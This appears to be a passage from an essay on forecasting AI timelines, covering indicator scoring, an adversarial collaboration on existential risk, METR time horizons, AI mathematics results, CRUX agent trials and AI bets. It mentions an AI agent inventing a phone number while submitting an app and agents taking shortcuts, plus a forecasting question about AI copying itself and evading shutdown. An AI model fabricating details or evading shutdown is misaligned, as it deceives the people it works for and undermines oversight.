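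An indicator can have a positive score even though the expected belief stays the same, because the belief may go up or down and the score counts movement in either direction.

Value of discrimination measures how far the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. If they give U the probabilities *a* and *b*, their disagreement is D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*), and

value of discrimination = disagreement now − expected disagreement once C is settled

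The two people usually differ on how likely C is, so the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds. In the worked example, the skeptics' 14% and the believers' 64% combine to about 35%. A positive score means the answer should bring the two people's views closer together, and a negative score means it should move them further apart.

The next table shows scores for the trial of research judgment, the benchmark, and a rare event in which a leading AI company lets AI choose its research projects. All the inputs are illustrative.

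| | Trial of research judgment | Benchmark saturates | AI chooses the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics' chance of it, if fast / if slow | 90% / 10% | 95% / 90% | 20% / 0.5% |
| Believers' chance of it, if fast / if slow | 80% / 40% | 95% / 90% | 20% / 1% |
| Skeptics afterward, if yes / if no | 32% / 0.6% | 5.3% / 2.6% | 68% / 4% |
| Believers afterward, if yes / if no | 75% / 33% | 61% / 43% | 97% / 55% |
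| Skeptics' uncertainty removed | 40% | 0.4% | 11% |
| Believers' uncertainty removed | 12% | 0.7% | 8% |
| Disagreement removed | 34% | 0.5% | 10% |

The rare event has by far the highest likelihood ratios, 40 for the skeptics and 20 for the believers, but it scores lower than the trial because it will probably not happen in either scenario. Rosenberg and colleagues use the term "red flags" for events that would cause great alarm, however unlikely. A list should include some red flags, since they are often easy to watch for, but a list of only red flags would probably barely move either camp.

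### The institute's adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute used these scores in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find tests that would change their minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier four-month tournament, neither side materially changed the other's views.

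The new study was about existential risk, and its results do not measure disagreement about timelines. Its ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years by 2100. Half of the 22 participants were worried about this and half were not, and the institute called the two groups "concerned" and "skeptics". The skeptics were not skeptical about timelines in the usual sense, since their median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% for the concerned group.

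The study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median unworried participant spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. Participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs by video every two weeks. In these calls, each had to summarize the other's view before they looked for cruxes together. Moderators ran about 35 of the calls. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, most of them questions that would have an answer by 2030. The participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and hour-long forecasts on four.

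For each question, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if it did not happen, using the rule that the two conditional chances, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average to the participant's current estimate of catastrophe.

The table gives some of the scores. The first two columns show how much of the median participant's uncertainty the answer should remove, and the last column shows how much of the disagreement between the median pair of opponents it should remove.

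| Question, due by 2030 | Worried | Unworried | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% | −10.33% |
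| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% | 2.11% |
| Superforecasters become over 90% sure that a technology able to wipe out humanity will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% | 0% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0% | 0% | 0.09% |

The percentages are small, and they can't be added together because the researchers did not ask for forecasts that assumed several answers at once. The scores are higher when each participant's best question is used. At least half of the worried participants had a question that would remove 5.3% or more of their uncertainty, and at least half of the unworried had one that would remove 9.5% or more. For a worried participant at 25%, a 5.3% reduction corresponds to a question with a 20% chance of a "yes", where a "yes" would lower the estimate to about 6% and a "no" would raise it to about 30%.

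By comparison, the trial of research judgment would remove 40% of the skeptics' uncertainty and 12% of the believers'. Scores that high for a real indicator would be a reason to recheck the inputs.

Each group's best question was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The unworried group would have learned nothing from the AI safety researchers, so if those researchers changed their minds, only the worried group would move. If the researchers kept their estimates, which both groups expected, the worried group would become slightly more worried and the gap would grow. Anyone designing a list for AI timelines should be careful with indicators like this, such as a well-known forecaster moving to earlier dates.

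### How the best crux would work

The question about METR did the most to bring opponents together. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs, it would have increased agreement more than any other question due by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the median pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
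|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk of catastrophe if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If METR finds the abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If METR finds nothing, which is about 78% likely based on their combined odds, they will disagree less. On average, the gap narrows. The institute calculated a narrowing of 1.22 points by taking 5.35% of the original gap, but the 5.35% is a reduction in the logarithmic measure and can't be applied to a gap in points. Weighting the gap under each outcome by its probability gives a narrowing of about 1 point.

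This pair would come to agree if years passed without the predicted danger. A list maker can count those years as evidence only if the indicator has a deadline, because otherwise the event could still happen later.

When the researchers scored the same question for the unworried group using that group's own low estimate of the chance that METR would find the abilities, it ranked eighth. When they used the worried group's estimate instead, its median value of information was more than a hundred times higher, and it ranked second. The worried group therefore had reason to expect the question to shift the unworried group's views considerably, while the unworried group had reason to expect very little change.

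### How little the groups converged

The unworried group's median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over the eight weeks, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Much of that fall had other causes. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had given more weight to futures in which AI takes control without killing everyone, partly because of discussions on the forum.

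At the end, each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the lack of movement. The study is moderate evidence against the expectation, held by some, that people who properly understood the opposing case would be persuaded by it.

The result is less discouraging for AI timelines than it looks, because an answer in 2030 provides limited evidence about a catastrophe that might come in 2090 but could provide much more about whether strong AGI will arrive by 2035.

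Extreme economic growth would also be clearer evidence about timelines than about extinction risk. The worried group gave a median chance of 43% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the unworried group gave 2%. Every forecast in the worried group was higher than every forecast in the unworried group. But participants disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk. Ten said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it by suggesting that people could control powerful AI, and four said it would make no difference. In a dispute about timelines, almost everyone would count such growth as evidence for the fast scenario.

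Mathematics is a similar case. In the study, learning whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems was expected to reduce the median worried participant's uncertainty by 0.29% and the median unworried participant's not at all. AI has since solved famous open problems, which timeline skeptics would find much harder to ignore. A list maker can therefore use the institute's scoring method but should collect new forecasts.

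### Objections to the study

The sample was small, and the institute chose the participants because they disagreed. The unworried had all put the chance of extinction below 1% in the earlier tournament, and the researchers expected the worried to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended or approved the experts in the worried group. Since nine of the unworried were superforecasters and all of the worried were specialists, the study cannot separate the effect of participants' views from that of their professions.

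This selection matters when interpreting the lack of convergence. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that failing to move smart people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against an argument. The evidence is weaker here than it would be with randomly picked superforecasters, because the institute picked people who had already considered the question and settled on a very low number.

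To test how much the rankings depended on chance, the researchers repeatedly drew new groups of 11 at random from their participants. The worried group's top questions usually stayed near the top. Among the unworried, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the draws, but the order of most other questions was largely due to chance. The table is therefore good evidence that some questions matter much more than others, but weak evidence about whether a question ranks fifth or fifteenth.

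Another complaint is that ten-minute forecasts are shallow. *the rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* says the institute explains disagreement better than others do, but that its cruxes still do not help readers improve their model of the world. The essay quotes Eli Lifland, who wanted deep research into specific topics instead of "shallow guesses". The institute did collect longer explanations for the four hour-long questions, and one of those supports the complaint. In ten-minute forecasts, the median worried participant said that two escalating disasters caused by AI would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. When the participants spent an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

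Readers and participants also found the wording of the best crux unclear. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong pointed out that the crux's criteria differ greatly in difficulty, and that meeting one of them would take a team of human engineers if the AI model was built to run on specialized hardware. An unworried participant objected that AI might only barely have all three abilities. People may have been forecasting different events, in which case some of the measured disagreement is about what the crux means.

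Rosenberg and colleagues accept that better questions may also exist, and they invited readers to find some. But they are too pessimistic in arguing that no single question is likely to settle a large disagreement because, if one could, the two sides would already disagree less. A question can settle much of a large disagreement if the two sides expect different answers to it and would interpret each answer in the same way. For example, their report describes an imaginary pair, at 1% and 40%, who agree about what explosive economic growth would mean and disagree only about whether it will happen. Learning the answer would remove 99% of their disagreement.

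The hardest problem is that people may not predict their own reactions accurately. Worried participants mostly did not expect new AI policies to change their estimates much, but during the study three of them lowered their estimates because of how governments and the public were responding, one from 60% to 30%.

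## Why the same evidence can leave both camps unmoved

Two people can see the same result, update correctly and end up further apart. Suppose an AI agent completes a software project that would take a person a month. Believers start with a 60% probability of the fast scenario and think the result is three times as likely there as in the slow one, so they rise to about 82%. Skeptics start at 5%. They suspect that companies whose methods were nearing their limits would concentrate on this kind of task, because a computer can grade it. They therefore think the result is only 0.8 times as likely in the fast scenario as in the slow one, and they fall to about 4%. The gap grows from 55 percentage points to about 78.

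Both camps have the arithmetic right but disagree about what the result means. More results of the same kind may not settle that disagreement.

### Signals of uncertain meaning

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage gave a reason to expect two people who see the same evidence to end up agreeing, however different their priors. If the evidence is informative, anyone who does not rule out the truth in advance will eventually learn it. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) showed in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that this argument also requires both people to know how often each signal would appear if each possibility were true.

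One of their examples is a university president who has to approve a promotion. The department head has told the president that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in that journal would impress the president, and five would be more impressive still. But if the candidate had 2,000 papers there, the president would start to doubt the department head's claim. Similarly, nuclear residue at three sites suggests a secret weapons program, while residue everywhere in the country suggests a faulty instrument.

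The same can happen with AI benchmarks. Suppose several hundred benchmarks, enough to rule out luck, show that AI saturates 80% of them within a year of their release. If believers think that rate is 3 times as likely in the fast scenario as in the slow one, and skeptics think it is 0.8 times as likely, their probabilities for the fast scenario settle at 82% and 4%. Another thousand benchmarks with the same rate would not change them, and both camps would predict the next year's results correctly. The two teams' joint statement fits this pattern, since they largely agreed about coming test scores but disagreed about their significance.

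Even slight doubt about the signals can keep two people from ever agreeing. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that each person can be almost certain of learning the truth and also almost certain that the two will never agree, because each expects the other to misread the evidence. Disagreement can persist if people treat very surprising rates as unlikely but still worth considering, and it fades if they treat them as practically impossible.

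The theorem is about ideal reasoners with endless data, so it does not predict what will happen to two real camps by 2029. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that the two people's beliefs can stay very close for long periods before separating again. A list could therefore bring believers and skeptics together for a couple of years without settling their dispute, which would require evidence about what the signals mean.

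### How a side assumption absorbs a surprise

Every test of a theory also relies on other assumptions, such as that the instrument works. A failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) uses two planets to illustrate how people can keep a theory when evidence seems to contradict it. Astronomers had long known that Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and attributed the deviation to an unseen planet, and a year later observers found Neptune. Le Verrier then explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity later accounted for the orbit without it. Israeli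 analysts in 1973 similarly protected their theory by taking the Egyptian build-up for another exercise.

Gershman uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens to calculate how much a surprise should damage the main belief. If *b* is the old belief and *s* is the person's confidence in the side assumption, then

new belief = *b* × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *s* × *b*)

The formula assumes that the result is impossible if the main belief and the side assumption are both true, and certain otherwise. Real cases are less clear-cut, but the formula shows how much depends on *s*.

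Suppose a skeptic who is 95% sure of the slow scenario sees AI pass a test of research judgment. The pass counts against the slow scenario if we accept the side assumption that the test really measures research judgment. If a believer who is 60% sure of the fast scenario sees AI fail the test, treating the failure as evidence against that scenario relies on a different side assumption, that the AI had adequate software tools.

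| Confidence in the side assumption | Skeptic's belief in the slow scenario after a pass | Believer's belief in the fast scenario after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 43% |
| 90% | 66% | 13% |
| 99% | 16% | 1.5% |

In the first row, the skeptic's main belief drops only from 95% to 90%, because the skeptic blames the result almost entirely on the test. If the skeptic had considered the two questions independent, confidence in the test would drop from 50% to about 5%.

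Gershman stresses that this resistance follows from ordinary probability and does not require wishful thinking. That is a fair defense of people who doubted the test all along, but not of someone who was 90% sure of the test beforehand and, after seeing the result, remembers having been 50% sure. An outsider can't tell the two apart unless they wrote down their confidence before the result.

### METR's time horizon

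The most disputed measurement in the timelines debate is METR's "time horizon", the task length at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to show how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

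GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean the agent works alone for two hours.

By March 2026, METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI explained that the interval was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving METR with too few failures to locate its limit. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above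 16 hours were unreliable.

METR then looked for harder tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added in their title that these abilities were getting harder to measure. Their update included much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarized a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

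Believers see the growth in METR time horizons as evidence that AGI is near. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, up from about threefold before 2024, and takes this rate to suggest a median of three years to AGI. It also expects the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) argues more generally that people who distrust speculation and want clear empirical trends used to have good reason to favor long timelines, but doubts that they still do. An unimpressed commenter on the piece asked whether the new evidence was just AI revenue and the METR graph.

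### Objections to the time horizon

Some critics dispute the numbers. *How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing large conclusions about AGI timelines from 14 samples. In March 2025, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes, although the model succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. Its failure on every task lasting two to four hours pulled the fitted curve down.

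METR partly fixed this in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also disclosed that correcting one mistake had reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

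These errors affect the trend much less than they affect individual models' horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

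Another objection is that equal multiples of human time are not equally difficult steps for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This casts doubt on the earlier part of the curve but supports the believers on the later part, because the rise from about one hour in early 2025 to about 12 hours a year later came in the range where gains are harder.

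The most important objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy, because they are self-contained and a computer can grade them. METR agrees. It compares its human experts to new hires who don't know the project, reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed greatly. Another objection is that a 50% success rate is a low standard. METR replies that the trend at 80% is very similar, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

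Data from inside AI companies make the gap look large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario overshot them by factors of 111 and 114. These ratios are less precise than they look because Naam inferred the METR values from a general index of AI capability.

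OpenAI's own report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), can support either camp. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Skeptics will notice that this is far below a 12-hour horizon, and believers that it is up from 23% in March. Newsroom America mentions a similar case, a heavily redacted METR study from November which claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Some people feared that full self-improvement had begun, but the Amdahl model also allows a speedup of about two once AI has taken over the engineering.

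Believers and skeptics could accept every number in this dispute and keep their forecasts, because they disagree about whether progress on tidy tasks carries over to messy ones. Testing AI on more tidy tasks cannot settle that disagreement.

### The mathematics results of 2026

In November 2025, both teams behind the joint statement thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Ten months later, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems.

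These results are new knowledge, and they came more than two years before the date in the prediction. Whether they refute the prediction depends partly on the word "independently". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, though OpenAI denies having seen that work. The October manuscripts are more clearly independent. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. But people still chose the problems, and a skeptic may consider that the harder part of science.

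The skeptics' main defense is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. AI companies improve their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works best where a computer can recognize success, and less well where success is vague or slow to appear, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. If that explains the results, they are weak evidence of how well AI would do most jobs. Believers can answer that a proof mathematicians had failed to find for decades required original ideas, however the model was trained.

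The skeptics' explanation predates the September results. Participants at the 2025 workshop discussed the reply that rapid progress on easily checked tasks proves little. In the spring of 2026, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on. Narayanan and Kapoor had also warned in 2025 that a sudden breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their thesis. But the signatories of the joint statement did not exempt mathematics or say what they would conclude if the prediction failed.

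That omission makes the evidence hard to use now. Suppose skeptics would have said in 2025 that such results had a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 in the fast scenario and a 5% chance in the slow one. The ratio of 4 would raise a skeptic's probability for the fast scenario from 5% to about 17%. Today the same skeptic might feel that AI was always going to succeed early in mathematics and put both chances at 20%, which gives a ratio of 1 and no reason to update. A believer could make the opposite mistake and remember the 5% chance in the slow scenario as 1%. The believers on the joint statement had also thought the event improbable, so they can't claim that their view clearly predicted it.

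Experts close to the results also drew different lessons from them. In November 2026 AI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he now felt, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow, who also believes that P ≠ NP, stuck to an old prediction that no proof would appear in Fortnow's lifetime "by man or machine". Neither was forecasting strong AGI, but Fortnow's lifetime at least sets a deadline by which one of them could turn out to be wrong.

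### Recording the reading and testing the excuse

A forecaster who writes down an estimate in advance finds it harder to explain away a surprise. Cotra (2026) gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. On January 14, 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Within two months, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, did not take the exact number literally but still judged the forecast much too conservative. Without the January figures, a forecaster could easily have treated the jump as roughly what everyone expected.

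Kirgis and colleagues did something similar before their trial of AI research. They surveyed twelve coauthors, though one skipped some of the questions.

| What the coauthors forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The original authors rate a paper "weak accept" or better | Median 30% | They rejected both |
| The agents produce some findings that interest those authors | Median 60% | They did |
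| The agents take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not | 10 of 12 expected it | They did |
| The agents get stuck in a loop of errors | 9 of 11 expected it | They resolved all but one of the technical obstacles |

The last row is the most useful, because nearly everyone was too pessimistic about the engineering. Without the survey, the failure of both papers might have looked like a complete victory for the pessimists. The published answers cover what the agents would do, but they leave out how each coauthor's forecast of AI research automation would change as a result, which an indicator list also needs.

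In the survey, two-thirds of the coauthors also said in advance that a failed run might be due to the scaffold, the software that connects an AI model to its tools and keeps it working. The researchers could then test that explanation. They repeated one of the trials with a different model and scaffold, and nearly all the same failures appeared. In the earlier table, if a believer's confidence in the tools rose from 50% to 90%, a failure would lower their estimate to 13% instead of 43%.

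The repeat still left some grounds for dismissing the result. It covered only one of the two papers, and the researchers spent less time adapting the second scaffold. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited what Fable 5 could do in advanced AI research. A believer can therefore still say that the researchers tested the wrong model. The next trial should use a stronger model, and believers should say beforehand which model they would accept.

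The skeptics' explanation of the mathematics results can also be tested, and METR's November update began to do so. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its researchers scored them and considered none useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The skeptic Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks, was not surprised by the failures, and said much more work was needed. So far, the skeptics' assumption that AI's progress is confined to work a computer can check has held up, at least for public models. If AI starts designing evaluations that METR wants to use, skeptics will no longer be able to make that claim.

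Strevens's formula also shows how much a list gains from indicators whose possible flaws are independent. Suppose the skeptic who is 95% confident in the slow scenario has only 50% confidence in each of three tests, and AI passes all of them. If the tests share the same possible flaw, the skeptic's confidence in the slow scenario falls to 90%, just as it would after one test. If their possible flaws are independent, the slow scenario can still be true only if all three tests are flawed. The chance of that is 12.5%, so the skeptic's confidence falls to 70%.

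For AI research, Kirgis and colleagues distinguish three kinds of test. Automatic scoring is cheap and repeatable, but works only for narrow tasks. Submitting AI-written papers to conferences can test open-ended work, but a developer can submit many papers and mention only the acceptances. Conference reviewing is also erratic. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. Shadow evaluations are graded much more carefully, but the original authors may prefer their own approach.

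### Open-world evaluations and CRUX

Because open-world evaluations use long, messy tasks, they address the skeptics' complaint that benchmarks are too tidy. People may help the AI past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a website's check for robots, which addresses the believers' complaint that AI often fails benchmarks for trivial reasons. The evaluators then study logs of everything the agent did instead of relying on a single score.

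Kapoor and colleagues reviewed ten earlier examples. In February 2025, Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play the video game Pokémon Red, and the model stayed stuck in one part for nearly 80 hours. Most children finish the whole game in about 25 hours. A year later, Nicholas Carlini had Claude write a C compiler, a program that translates code into computer instructions, for about $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In another trial, hundreds of agents at the company Cursor spent a week building a web browser with over a million lines of code.

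Opinions on the compiler and the browser diverged sharply. Kapoor and colleagues blame this partly on a failure to specify what the trials were measuring. Both projects were impressive as evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task. They were less impressive as usable software, since users complained that the compiler failed on the simplest standard program. Stating in advance whether the trials were testing sustained work or usable software would have prevented much of the argument.

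CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations, is an attempt to run such trials regularly. It began with 17 researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry, whose expectations about AI vary. The plan was to run a new trial every one or two months. Kokotajlo and Cotra took part in conversations that informed the project.

Its first trial was the iPhone app that cost about $1,000 to publish. Kapoor and colleagues chose a simple breathing-exercise app because they were less interested in the code than in the other steps of publishing, such as handling certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's forms. After two dry runs, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 built and submitted the app in 45 minutes. Apple took ten days to approve it. The agent checked the app's status every five minutes, at a cost of $35 an hour, until it changed its method and cut the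 cost to $3 an hour.

Apple did not catch the phone number the agent had invented. Besides helping with the lost credentials, people intervened four times, each time because of Apple's rules or faults in the setup. The finished app works, except for its sound switch. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps.

The second trial, the pair of research papers, shows why logs are worth reading. The agents had access to AI reviewers, and their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It identified many of the same faults that the human experts later did. The agents could therefore find out that their work was poor but could not work out what to do about it, and a score alone would not have shown this. Other researchers can also use the logs. *Transect* (2026), a paper on observing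 long agent runs, uses the trial's data for a case study.

CRUX's leaders acknowledge that some of them are known for thinking runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon, and that this could affect which questions they choose and how they interpret the agents' failures. Their coauthors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or had committed to an idea too early. The best remedy for a list that believers must accept would be to have them help choose the next tasks and grade the results.

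The small number of trials is a harder problem. Two runs of the same AI model may differ more than two models do, so these trials are a poor way to compare models. Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), too many for anyone to read in full. The internet also changes between trials, so later agents may find hints that earlier ones did not have.

A single success is nevertheless more informative than a single failure. Suppose both camps agree that an agent would pass a given trial 70% of the time in the fast scenario and 10% of the time in the slow one. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 7. A failure has a ratio of one third, because the agent would fail 30% of the time in the fast scenario and 90% of the time in the slow one. Three failures in separate trials would have a combined ratio of 1/27, which is strong evidence for the slow scenario,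 but only if the trials do not share a faulty tool or a biased grader.

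## Writing indicators that can be settled without argument

Even an indicator with an excellent likelihood ratio settles nothing if the two camps argue about whether it happened. To prevent that argument, indicators need resolution criteria, which are written rules for when the event counts as having occurred and who decides. People have been betting on AI for years, and their disputes show which rules tend to be missing.

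### Scott Alexander's five pictures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader named Vitor $100 that AI image generators would learn to combine the parts of a scene as instructed. At the time, a model asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick would put the lipstick on the astronaut. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On June 1, 2025, the best available model would make ten pictures for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten was "correct in every particular". The writer Gwern would judge any disagreement.

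These terms are more precise than most, but people still argued about them for three years. In September 2022, Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, based on images from Google's Imagen. Imagen did not generate images of people, so Alexander had asked for robots instead and accepted a robot in a hat as a farmer, and readers protested. Edwin Chen of the data-labeling company Surge AI then had professional graders judge the pictures, and they passed only one prompt.

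| Date | Model | Judged by | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI's graders | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI's graders | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| About the same time | Imagen 3 | Another blogger | 4 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 |

The disputes were about small details, such as whether a basketball was red or orange, or who wears the hat in "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat". Surge AI's graders decided it was the cat. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gives the score of 4, based on four pictures per prompt instead of ten. Forecasters did badly because they had to predict the grader's decisions as well as the technology. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality*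 (2022), they gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen during 2023, and none did.

By late 2024 Alexander could no longer reach Chen and let the bet run to its deadline. The last set of pictures was so much better that the details hardly mattered. Gwern judged the ball to be red after allowing for the picture's yellow tint.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on December 30, 2024, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on whether AI will be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. A panel of judges with broad discretion will decide whether each task was feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody tried it.

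| Task | How it looks in late 2026 | Wording that could decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Understand a new film | Plausible, no agreed test | "know when to laugh" |
| Understand a new novel | Probably met | "reliably" |
| Write biographies and obituaries | Plausible, no agreed test | "obvious" errors |
| Write legal briefs | Plausible, no agreed test | one brief, or every brief? |
| Master a new video game in hours | Partly met | "almost any" |
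| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Met on some attempts | "reliably" |
| Convert published proofs into checkable form | Probably met, formal test not run | 20 out of 20 |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | Open | "caliber" |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Open | "caliber" |
| Make a Nobel-caliber discovery | Arguably met | "little or no human involvement" |

Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, put the number solved at "approximately zero" in September. Taylor, an outside scorer, was slightly more generous in *2025 in AI predictions*, and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task by the end of 2025. Marcus's count is defensible only on the strictest reading of the terms. In the MirrorCode test, described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, AI has to rebuild a program after using it but without seeing its code. Some of the programs have 16,000 to 87,000 lines,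 and AI rebuilt 17 of the 25 perfectly at least once. A judge could still object that succeeding once is not "reliably", or that a working program is not the "natural language specification" in the terms.

Marcus also wrote before November, when Anthropic's Levent Alpöge posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. Linford (2026), in *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker*, reports that the code compiled in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, and that a prose draft ran past 250,000 pages. Nobody doubts the importance of the result, but the judges would have to interpret two phrases before they could count it, because mathematics has no Nobel Prize and Alpöge, a mathematician, worked on the proof.

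Their answer could decide the bet. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Brundage cannot win without at least one of the three prize-caliber tasks, because there are only seven others.

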